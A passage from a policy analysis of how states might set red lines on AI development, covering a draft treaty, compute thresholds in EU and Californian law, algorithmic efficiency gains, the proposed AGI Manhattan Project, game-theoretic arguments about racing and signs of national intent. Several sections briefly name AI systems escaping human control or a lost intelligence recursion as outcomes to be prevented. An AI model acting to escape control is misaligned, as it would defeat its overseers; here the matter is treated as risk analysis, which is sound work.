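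In Aguirre's example, the American government first asks companies to pause and warns other countries that it may lift the pause if they don't take similar steps. The threat is credible because many Americans would be glad to resume, but carrying it out would restart the race that the pause was meant to end.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit superintelligence for about 20 years. It would also ban AIs that substantially improve other AIs, systems that could escape human control, and agents that pursue open-ended goals of their own. These categories describe the danger much better than a limit on computing operations does, but they are harder to apply. A government would have to decide what counts as a substantial improvement, and Anthropic has had trouble with similar questions internally.

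*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that a single international institution should develop advanced AI while its members enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Whether a project crosses the red line therefore depends on who runs it. Only members would share the benefits, which gives other countries a reason to join. But a power that stayed out might see the consortium itself as a destabilizing AI project that it ought to sabotage.

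| Plan | Trigger | Type | Who observes | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* | A country outside the agreement builds a chip cluster | Activity | Intelligence agencies | Airstrike if necessary |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, undeclared clusters or banned research | Activity, with intent presumed for illegal training | Inspectors, American and Chinese intelligence | Sanctions, then sabotage or attack |
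| *Keep the Future Human* | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP or running above 10²⁰ operations a second | Activity | American regulators at first | Licensing rules at home; the US pause may end if others refuse |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, or AI that improves AI, escapes control or pursues open-ended goals | Mostly capability | National regulators, later an international body | Legal prohibition |
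| Hausenloy and colleagues | Advanced AI development outside the consortium | Activity | Member states | Moratorium enforced by members |

These plans differ on whether to prohibit the danger itself or something easier to count. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues that policies which do not directly target superintelligence will fail to prevent it. It opposes a ban on new data centres in a single country because AI companies want superintelligence and would look for another way to get it. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit what a model can do. They settled for limiting computing power because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and once someone has measured them, the model already exists and can be stolen.

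ControlAI's objection is strongest against a ban in a single country. A limit on every country's chips, and on research into using fewer of them, would close off more of the alternatives, but it would also be a far bigger imposition.

### The case for an early line

The draft sets its red lines on chips and computing power, as Abecassis had wanted some months earlier. Such lines do well on his three conditions. A numerical limit is easy to communicate. Chips are fairly easy to monitor, because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and another, ASML, makes all the machines needed to print them. Inspectors also have experience of similar work at nuclear sites around the world, where the International Atomic Energy Agency operates more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The third condition, that a rival cannot build dangerous AI without crossing the line, holds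 as long as building it requires a large training run.

A numerical limit is clear only if states can measure compliance accurately. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s, American officials said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded this limit, while other experts blamed errors in converting seismic readings into explosive yields. Inspectors inside a data centre should be able to count operations more accurately than that, but a government watching from abroad would have to rely on estimates.

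The main drawback of drawing the line early is that it forbids a great deal of harmless work. The draft would have banned R1, which millions of people have used without any catastrophe. The research restrictions go further, because signatories would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and keep track of their jobs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, so this may be feasible, but many of those people would surely object.

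They acknowledge other drawbacks, including lost medical and economic benefits, leaks of sensitive information, losses for investors and new powers that a repressive government could abuse. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify accepting all of these. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that the danger begins far above 10²⁴ FLOP, will find the drawbacks much too great.

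An early line also makes force harder to justify. If a country secretly trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the result would probably be no better than models that anyone can download, and bombing the data centre would hardly be the proportionate response that Article XII requires. Other governments would probably wait. The country could then try 4 × 10²⁴, and then 10²⁵. An attack would become proportionate at some higher threshold, but the draft doesn't specify it.

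The treaty does offer some protection against these salami tactics. The Executive Council can respond to a small violation by increasing monitoring, requiring the country to surrender some chips or calling for sanctions, so governments have options between war and doing nothing. But these penalties also require consensus, which makes them more useful against other countries than against the United States or China.

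The line may also no longer be early. The draft is meant to halt progress before AI can automate AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. Inspectors would now also have to check what the permitted chips were being used for, and Scher and colleagues concede that such checks would be more invasive and might be unreliable.

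### Whether the great powers would sign

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept such a treaty. In the version of their paper that a conference published in July 2026, they still wrote that the political will did not exist.

Under such a treaty, the United States and China would have to let each other's inspectors into their data centres. The United States would also give up its lead in the most advanced AI, and China would give up hope of overtaking it. Both would have to pull back from what they were already doing. Schelling called making a state do this compellence, and it is harder to achieve than deterrence. A treaty makes it easier because both sides pull back together, the limits specify how far they must go, and the 120-day deadline for registering chips sets a date.

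A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and, before it left, hand over or disable all its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still be attacked afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. They have in mind North Korea, which withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. But a great power that doubts the danger of superintelligence is unlikely to sign away the right to its own data centres.

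Making every promise conditional can reduce the risk of joining a treaty. ControlAI recommends agreements under which no country has to restrain itself alone. Such agreements would address the fear of being the only one to stop, though a country might still worry that others were cheating.

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once. It suggests that the United States and China could start by promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They could then set up secure lines of communication and warn each other of major training runs, and negotiate limits later. MIRI adds that political will often appears suddenly, perhaps after an alarming accident. Even if the two countries never agreed on limits, the warnings would be useful because they would make a large training run less likely to look like a secret bid for dominance.

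Without a treaty, either government could still announce the same limits and threaten to attack anyone who exceeded them. But it would have no inspectors in its rival's data centres and no agreed procedure for complaints. Its rival would also be exceeding the limits from the first day, just as Iran was already enriching uranium when the United States demanded that it stop all enrichment.

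## Compute thresholds in law and their record

Domestic law already uses training compute as a threshold, first in the United States and then in the European Union and California. None of these laws forbids a large training run, but a developer that crosses the threshold has to file reports, test its models or publish a safety plan. The laws therefore show how well a compute threshold identifies dangerous models, but not whether a state would use force to uphold one.

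### What the three laws require

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required any company planning a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Department of Commerce, share the results of its safety tests and describe how it would protect the finished model from theft. For models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The EA Crux Project's *Compute Thresholds* compares this to the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any released model was known to have crossed the general threshold. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have crossed it, xAI's Grok-3, was released a month later.

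The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk to public safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

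These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (The EU also amended the Act in 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing notes that this postponed a separate set of rules for high-risk AI systems.)

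California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and returned to the American figure of 10²⁶. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total covers both the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Developers above the threshold must disclose information about their models and report critical safety incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties. Those earning less than $500 million have lighter duties. Brookings describes the aim as "structured transparency", which would build evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recounts that New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws. Congress had not passed a comprehensive one by September 2026.

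### Why lawmakers count operations

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for using compute because it correlates with what a model can do, developers can quantify it early in a project, and outsiders can check the figure. They recommend using it to identify models that deserve further scrutiny and leaving the judgement about danger to later tests.

A 2025 study for the Commission with the same main title, by Erben, Negele and colleagues including Heim, adds that compute tracks cost, so the burden falls on the companies best able to bear it. Training runs this expensive are planned in advance, so a developer should normally know one to three weeks before the main run begins that its model will cross the threshold.

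*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, relies on the same connection, holding that computing power correlates strongly with capability. It compares AI chips to uranium, the resource that let governments control the spread of nuclear weapons. The claimed correlation is reasonable for models built at about the same time with similar methods, but much weaker for models built several years apart.

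Training compute is also an imperfect guide to danger, even where it correlates with capability. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Cohere sells AI models and has an interest in lighter regulation, but Erben and colleagues make the related point that a model's skill may become less dangerous once people have built defences against it, even though the model and its training compute stay the same.

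### How many models have crossed

The fullest public count of models at or above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP comes from Epoch AI, not from a government. Its list from mid-2025 has 33 models. Epoch thought another 22 were probably below the threshold but could not rule them out. It considers only nine of the 33 estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative.

The uncertainty exists because many developers no longer publish the size of their models or how much data they use. Where these figures were missing, Epoch often estimated training compute from a model's test scores. It checked this method on models whose training compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. Anyone relying on the estimate would have wrongly concluded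 that Alibaba had crossed the threshold.

Only two models on the list have estimates above 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law and in the revoked US executive order. Epoch is fairly sure of its estimate for Grok-3, 4.6 × 10²⁶. It estimates 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 but thinks the true number could be between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶, so the model may be below the threshold.

Both counts are bound to be out of date. Based on the trend at the time, Epoch AI forecast about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. A threshold that originally covered only a few of the most advanced models would then cover a large part of the industry.

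That is a practical problem for whoever has to examine the models. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each model on Epoch's year-old list.

### How the number drifts away from the danger

If better algorithms make training *g* times as efficient each year, then

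compute needed after *t* years = compute needed now ÷ *g*ᵗ.

Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and *g* is 3. After three years the same result needs

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A developer could then build a model that would reach California's threshold if trained with today's methods, but use far less computing than even the EU's threshold. It would need slightly less computing than DeepSeek used for R1.

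Threefold a year is close to the long-run average. A 2024 study estimated a gain of 22,000 times over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. More recent estimates are often higher but very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines test results from many models, has a central estimate of six, and nine for the models with the most efficient algorithms. Its wider range runs from 1 (no gain) to 50.

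| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after three years for a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now | Time until that result needs only 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 40 months |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 9 times | 1.4 × 10²³ | 13 months |

Real progress is probably less smooth than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the past gain to a couple of big changes, above all the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A threshold might therefore stay meaningful for several years and then become outdated soon after somebody invents a better design.

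The same research found that the gains depend on scale. In very small training runs, of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations tested together made training only about eight times as efficient. At the scale of a large 2023 run, the calculated gain from the switch to transformers alone was a factor of about 350. Small secret projects may therefore benefit less from new algorithms than large ones do, which is mildly reassuring.

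Developers can also improve a model after its initial training. California's law partly addresses this by counting reinforcement learning, which a limit on pretraining loss would miss, but it does not count the computing a model uses to answer questions. OpenAI's o1 and similar models do better when they work on a problem for longer, so their owner can get better answers without adding to the training total. These models are also harder to count, because Epoch's method of working backwards from test scores fails for them.

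Another shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, giving it some of the older model's skills with a fraction of the original computation. Regulators must decide how much of the first model's training to count toward the second model's total. Erben and colleagues suggest counting all computation that contributes directly to changing a model's parameters, with specific exceptions. They warn that any definition will encourage designs that obey the rule while defeating its purpose. Altman expects rivals to treat an incomplete red line the same way.

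When a training run is spread over several sites, a regulator with the developer's records can still add up the total compute. But a foreign government looking at satellite images might see four ordinary data centres and not know that they were training one model.

### Whether to raise the number or lower it

A government could respond to this drift by raising or lowering its line, depending on which models it wants to watch. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so a regulator that wants to keep watching only the most advanced models would have to raise a line at 10²⁶ to about 10²⁸ after three years. One that wants to keep watching every model with a particular level of ability would have to lower it to 3.7 × 10²⁴ over the same period, assuming the threefold annual gain. The first line would then be more than 3,000 times as high as the second.

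European officials have mostly heard arguments for raising the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend 10²⁶, because the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk and the Commission can examine only a limited number of models. They would review the threshold twice a year, and suggest that it could be tied to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of that run's size. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but in April 2026 Bertuzzi found that it had still not committed to doing so.

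A state trying to deter a rival would often need to lower its compute threshold over time. A model that could disable its power grid is just as threatening if it was cheap to train or lags behind the best available. California's legislators recognised this problem in SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation. A state that mainly fears a rival's lead has more reason to raise its threshold as the largest training runs grow, but it would first have to find out how large they are.

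### What would carry over to a threat between states

Compute thresholds would still give early warning if states used them in threats against each other. But the legal thresholds work mostly because of powers that a government has only over companies under its jurisdiction.

Checking a declared figure is a good example. Erben and colleagues want developers to calculate their compute twice, once from the size of the model and its data and once from the hardware. Suppose a company declares a model with 200 billion parameters, trained on seven trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes

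6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (7 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is just under the EU's line. If its records show 16,000 chips running for 30 days, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the hardware did about 1.7 × 10²⁵. The regulator can ask the company to account for the difference, and it can also question the cloud provider if the law allows, or protect an employee who comes forward.

A foreign government would usually have neither set of records. It could estimate the hardware from satellite images and chip purchases, or the training compute from test scores, if the rival published any. When Epoch tested its estimates from scores, the 90% error range extended to a factor of five. The compute used in the largest training runs grows by that much in about a year, so a government's estimate of when its rival reached the line could be off by a year. The government might not learn about a secret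 model at all. Even within the EU, the reach of the rules has been a matter of legal argument, and the Act exempts some models used for research before they reach the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models kept inside a company may still be covered.

Errors also do much more harm between states. If the Commission misclassifies a harmless model, the developer has to do some unnecessary paperwork and can argue its case. A country whose data centre has been bombed by mistake has no comparable remedy. The European procedure does suggest a more cautious use of a compute threshold, in which crossing it is grounds for demanding an explanation and force is reserved for a rival that refuses to give one or whose explanation proves false. MIRI's draft treaty similarly gives an accused government five days to explain itself. Without a treaty, the rival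 may refuse simply because it doesn't want to reveal military secrets.

Revision is probably the hardest part to copy. When the Commission raises a threshold, companies get less paperwork. But if a state threatened to act at 10²⁵ and then moved its line to 10²⁶ just after a rival passed 10²⁵, the rival would reasonably conclude that the threat had been a bluff, even if the state had good technical reasons for the change. Lowering the line would cause the same problem as in MIRI's draft, where a training run could become illegal partway through.

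A state could reduce both problems by announcing a schedule for lowering the line, for example to a third of its previous level every year, so that rivals would expect the changes. But estimates of algorithmic progress vary so widely that the schedule could soon be badly wrong, and correcting it would raise the same suspicions. A rival would also have to believe that the next government would keep to the schedule, and the American order of 2023 lasted less than fifteen months.

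## The proposed Manhattan Project for AGI and other national bids

A limit on computing power applies equally to a consumer chatbot and a weapons programme that use the same number of operations. An intent-based trigger would distinguish them according to what a government is trying to achieve. The clearest candidate for such a trigger is a national project with the declared aim of building AGI first. An official American body recommended one in November 2024.

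### What the Commission recommended

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises Congress on how economic relations with China affect American security. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) begins by recommending that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

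The Commission suggested that Congress let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and that the secretary of defense give the AI industry's supplies a "DX rating", which moves government orders ahead of everyone else's. In Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, the policy analyst Dean Ball explained that this would put the government first in line for every AI chip Nvidia sold and for those already in American data centres, but would not let it seize private property.

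The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half matches the common use of the term, but the second is closer to superintelligence, so a foreign analyst could not tell from the definition how capable a system the United States meant to build.

The report offered little evidence for the proposal. Ball found that the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in its nearly 800 pages, and suspected that the commissioners had proposed the idea to see how people would react. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the report described the United States and China as "neck and neck" across emerging technologies, with the United States ahead in AI models. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters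 that China was racing towards AGI, but the report offered no evidence for this.

Beijing could have taken the recommendation seriously or discounted it. *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024) stressed that the Commission's members had approved the report unanimously and that it reflected a bipartisan consensus. But the Commission only advises, and *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, noted that Congress often ignores its advice.

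Congress had not created such a project when the Commission reported again a year later. The main proposal on AI chips in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is to put tracking technology in the chips and to rent China access to the best ones instead of selling them. Another recommendation, on competition with China in advanced technology, is classified. Officials in Beijing could conclude that the Commission had dropped the idea of a Manhattan Project, or they could wonder whether the classified recommendation includes it.

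### The decision tree

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues treat the proposal as a bid for a "strategic monopoly" and reject it. They picture a compound in the American desert, full of chips obtained under emergency powers and staffed by top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese nationals. The Commission's recommendation mentions neither a compound nor a monopoly, so this is an interpretation of American intent by Americans.

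Their decision tree follows the project to its possible endings.

| Does China sabotage the project? | Who pulls ahead? | What happens to the intelligence recursion? | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | – | Escalation |
| No | China | China keeps control | United States crushed |
| No | China | China loses control | Everyone dies |
| No | United States | It keeps control and builds a superweapon | China crushed |
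| No | United States | It keeps control but gets no superweapon | Escalation |
| No | United States | It loses control | Everyone dies |

The fifth row is the most relevant to a trigger based on intent. The project has hardly changed the balance of power, yet Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to condemn it as a severe escalation because the United States tried to gain a monopoly.

The United States gets what it wanted only in the fourth row, which requires four things: China holds back, the United States pulls ahead, its engineers keep control, and they produce a superweapon. If each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. At 80% each, it is about 41%. The tree contains no probabilities, so it shows how many ways the project could go wrong but not how likely they are. It also leaves out the case where the United States holds back and China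 does not, which a defender of racing would raise first.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to act because satellites could easily find the compound and missiles could hit it, while waiting would mean accepting either American dominance or the risk of an American accident. There is some historical reason to doubt this. They mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It let the programme go ahead, even though China plainly intended to build a bomb.

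Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. In that case, the project's activity would trigger the attack, and its founding years earlier would have served mainly as a warning.

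### "The Manhattan Trap"

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that two beliefs that justify a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The second is that governments understand this and act to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both beliefs for the sake of argument.

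The first danger is war, because a government that held these beliefs would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was complete, hoping to keep the fighting limited. Spying would not solve the problem, since the United States loses its lead if China can steal the American research, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

The second danger is loss of control. The advantage would be decisive only if progress were sudden, because rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene in time, and sudden progress is the hardest kind to control. The third danger is that a project meant to defend democracy might end it at home, because whoever controlled a system able to overpower foreign armies could probably overpower their own country's institutions too.

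Katzke and Futerman see only three conditions under which a state could race without a serious risk of war:

1. Its rivals have not grasped what superintelligence would mean. But then they are not racing, and the reason for the project disappears.
2. The project stays secret. This is unlikely, because rivals can watch energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
3. Its rivals think they can win. The race must then be so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

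They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to do so. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth

2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*.

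Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even weak evidence of the rival's restraint would do.

Advocates of racing assume a different game, which *Against racing to AGI* sets out as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, a state's expected payoff is 3*p* from holding back and 2 + 2*p* from racing. The payoff from racing is higher for every *p*, so a state that sees the world this way will race even if it is certain that its rival won't.

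The figures in both games are illustrative, but they reflect a real disagreement about whether winning alone is better than mutual restraint. If the lone racer's payoff in Katzke and Futerman's game were 9 instead of 2, the confidence each state needs in the other's restraint would rise from 11% to 50%, and states would need much better evidence of each other's intentions.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead, with equally bad results. So it continues, but it would stop if it could bring its estimate for China below 10%. Misjudging a rival's intent by ten or fifteen percentage points could change whether a state races.

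### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in June 2024. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" some of it to make superintelligence safe, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

Katzke and Futerman's third condition addresses this argument. A lead large enough to allow extra safety work is also large enough to frighten China, so Aschenbrenner's argument depends on China watching the lead grow without acting. The leader also might not use its lead for safety work, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would.

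But a defender of racing has two good replies. The first is that nuclear weapons might deter China from attacking even if it felt threatened, for reasons Rendall and colleagues themselves give. The second, which concerns the first condition, is that the United States could race now as insurance against a rival that does not yet grasp the importance of superintelligence but might later. Katzke and Futerman overlook this because they assume that a state would race only because a rival already is.

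*Against racing to AGI* lists further motives for developing AI quickly, including earlier cures for disease and the need for advanced models to test safety methods on. These motives don't require a state project that aims at dominance. In the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, the economist Sebastien Laye argued that the United States should lead in AI, but he rejected the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman also distinguish a general technological lead from a race to superintelligence, a distinction that a rival would have to make from outside.

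### Four real programmes

The largest public programmes of recent years show how hard that is. The table describes each as its sponsors presented it.

| Programme | Stated aim | Scale | Secrecy | State control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, United States (November 2025) | Faster scientific discovery with AI | 17 national laboratories and their supercomputers | Public order, some classified work | High: the Department of Energy runs it with private partners |
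| Stargate, United States (January 2025) | Data centres for OpenAI, which seeks AGI | $500 billion over four years | Public sites, secret research | Low: private money with presidential support |
| China's national AI plans (2017 and 2025) | World leadership by 2030 and wide use of AI in the economy | Core industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030 | Published plans, secret military work | Mixed: the state sets targets and provides funds, companies build most models |
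| AI gigafactories, European Union (February 2025) | Computing power for European companies and scientists | About 100,000 advanced chips per site | Public plans and funding | Shared between public bodies and companies |

A programme's name and budget are both poor guides to its purpose. President Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, but set no goal of AGI. A Chinese analyst would notice, though, that the laboratories involved include those that design American nuclear weapons. Stargate has a less warlike name but is closer to the Manhattan Project in size. Its planned budget averages $125 billion a year, or about 0.4% of an American economy of $30 trillion, the same percentage that Hendrycks and colleagues give for the Manhattan Project.

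Neither programme matches what the Commission recommended, since one has state control but not the goal of AGI, and the other has only the goal. They are probably not two halves of one plan, but a rival could not rule that out from published documents.

American officials have similar trouble with China. Rendall and colleagues report that China's public statements and behavior don't suggest it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes a different kind of bid for power, in which Chinese companies' open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are part of a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent. The committee draws a comparison with Huawei, the telecoms company whose cheap equipment American networks later had to remove. It may be right about the strategy, but giving a model away seems unlikely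 to bring China a decisive military advantage from it.

The European sites have enough chips to exceed the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty within hours. They would still probably not alarm Beijing or Washington, because they are meant to serve many outside users and the EU has no unified army that could exploit a breakthrough. A rival therefore judges intent largely by what it already believes about the state concerned, and rivals that already fear each other will be the least able to recognise ordinary industrial policy.

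### Costly and cheap signs

A sign of intent is informative if a state would rarely show it without having that intent. In terms of probability,

odds after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if the state seeks dominance ÷ chance if it does not).

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival state is seeking dominance, and then the rival's leader gives a speech about winning the AI race. If 90% of leaders seeking dominance would give such a speech, and 60% of other leaders would too, the analyst's estimate should rise only to about 14%. Suppose instead that the rival buries its main data centre. If 40% of states seeking dominance would do that, but only 4% of others, the estimate should rise from 10% to about 53%. These figures are invented, but they show why an unusual and expensive step deserves more weight than a common and easy one.

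Company mission statements, like speeches, take little effort to make. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries. A state that treated the stated goal of building AGI as its trigger for action would have had far too many targets, most of them harmless.

Secrecy is more informative, depending on what the state hides. Companies routinely conceal how they train their models because competitors would copy them. Concealing the existence of a large data centre is much harder and means giving up outside customers and investors. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. But the lack of known secret sites is weak evidence that none exist, since well-hidden sites would not be known. The USCC presumes that China is probably hiding its most advanced quantum computing work, and inspections of known sites could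 not disprove that.

The concentration of chips and staff may be the best sign of a national bid for AGI. A government that used DX ratings to take chips away from paying customers, or merged competing laboratories into one, would be giving up revenue and competition for a single goal. Ball's article in Hyperdimensional quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who said in 2024 that China could put a million chips in one data centre but had not yet made the effort to centralise them.

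Katzke and Futerman argue that outsiders could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI because it would have to be concentrated in the very largest data centres. They concede that training across scattered sites or better algorithms could change this. Size alone has become a weak test, because companies now build enormous data centres to serve ordinary customers. A better test would be whether those data centres have been diverted from their customers.

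Restraint can also mean giving up an advantage. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as evidence that the United States has not consistently been racing. The decision is better evidence than any speech, because a government that thought chips would decide its survival would hardly let its main rival buy them.

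### Hardened sites and private firms

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling it would be difficult, and adding many more chips later would be nearly impossible. Few companies would have a commercial reason to accept these drawbacks.

But a state might accept it out of fear. If rivals openly threaten to sabotage AI projects, even a government with no wish for dominance has a reason to protect its data centres. Such threats make hardening more common and so less informative. Suppose they led 20% of peaceful states to bury a major site, instead of 4%. In the example above, the same discovery would then raise the analyst's belief from 10% to only 18%.

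Location causes a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, but a government that did this would end up with something like the desert compound they warn against. They also note that rumours of fortification alone could cause alarm, and they propose formal understandings not to fortify, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Under such an agreement, a buried site would again be a clear sign, because building it would break a promise.

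A trigger based on a state's intent is harder to apply to private firms. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" to build superintelligence are already under way. No government decided to start these projects, so a threat addressed to a government may not reach the people who set the goal. The government could stop them, but it would have to restrain its own most valuable companies at a rival's demand.

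A rival might not accept the distinction between state and private projects. The Decoder describes Chinese efforts to develop advanced AI as "state-led and seemingly private", and Chinese officials could see Stargate the same way, since OpenAI and its partners announced it at the White House.

A narrower trigger would be the founding of a national project. A rival could simply say "do not create a state programme to acquire AGI first", and would easily notice a law with a budget. But a government could assemble the same programme through separate contracts, priority ratings and security rules, each of which would look like normal policy. It could also leave the work to a company and take the company over when superintelligence was close. Its intent would be obvious by then, but its rival would have very little time to respond.

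## Acting on a rival's lead or on what its AI can do

A government that cannot tell what a rival's AI project is for can still try to judge how advanced the project is. It might act once the rival is too far ahead, or once the rival's systems can do something dangerous, regardless of who is ahead. In 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report relevant to each possibility.

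### What Stokes recommended and what the press reported

CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*, by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, on 27 August 2026. Stokes examines how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China if it were imminent or already existed. He does not predict whether it will arrive.

Two of Stokes's nine recommendations would help to define a trigger. One is to develop a technically sophisticated way to track both the inputs to AGI and "key performance thresholds" for the most advanced systems. Inputs such as chips could support an activity-based trigger and performance thresholds a capability-based one, but the recommendation does not specify any thresholds. The other is to hold an exercise that tests when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes also wants the United States to talk to China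 about AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. None of the nine recommendations mentions a military strike.

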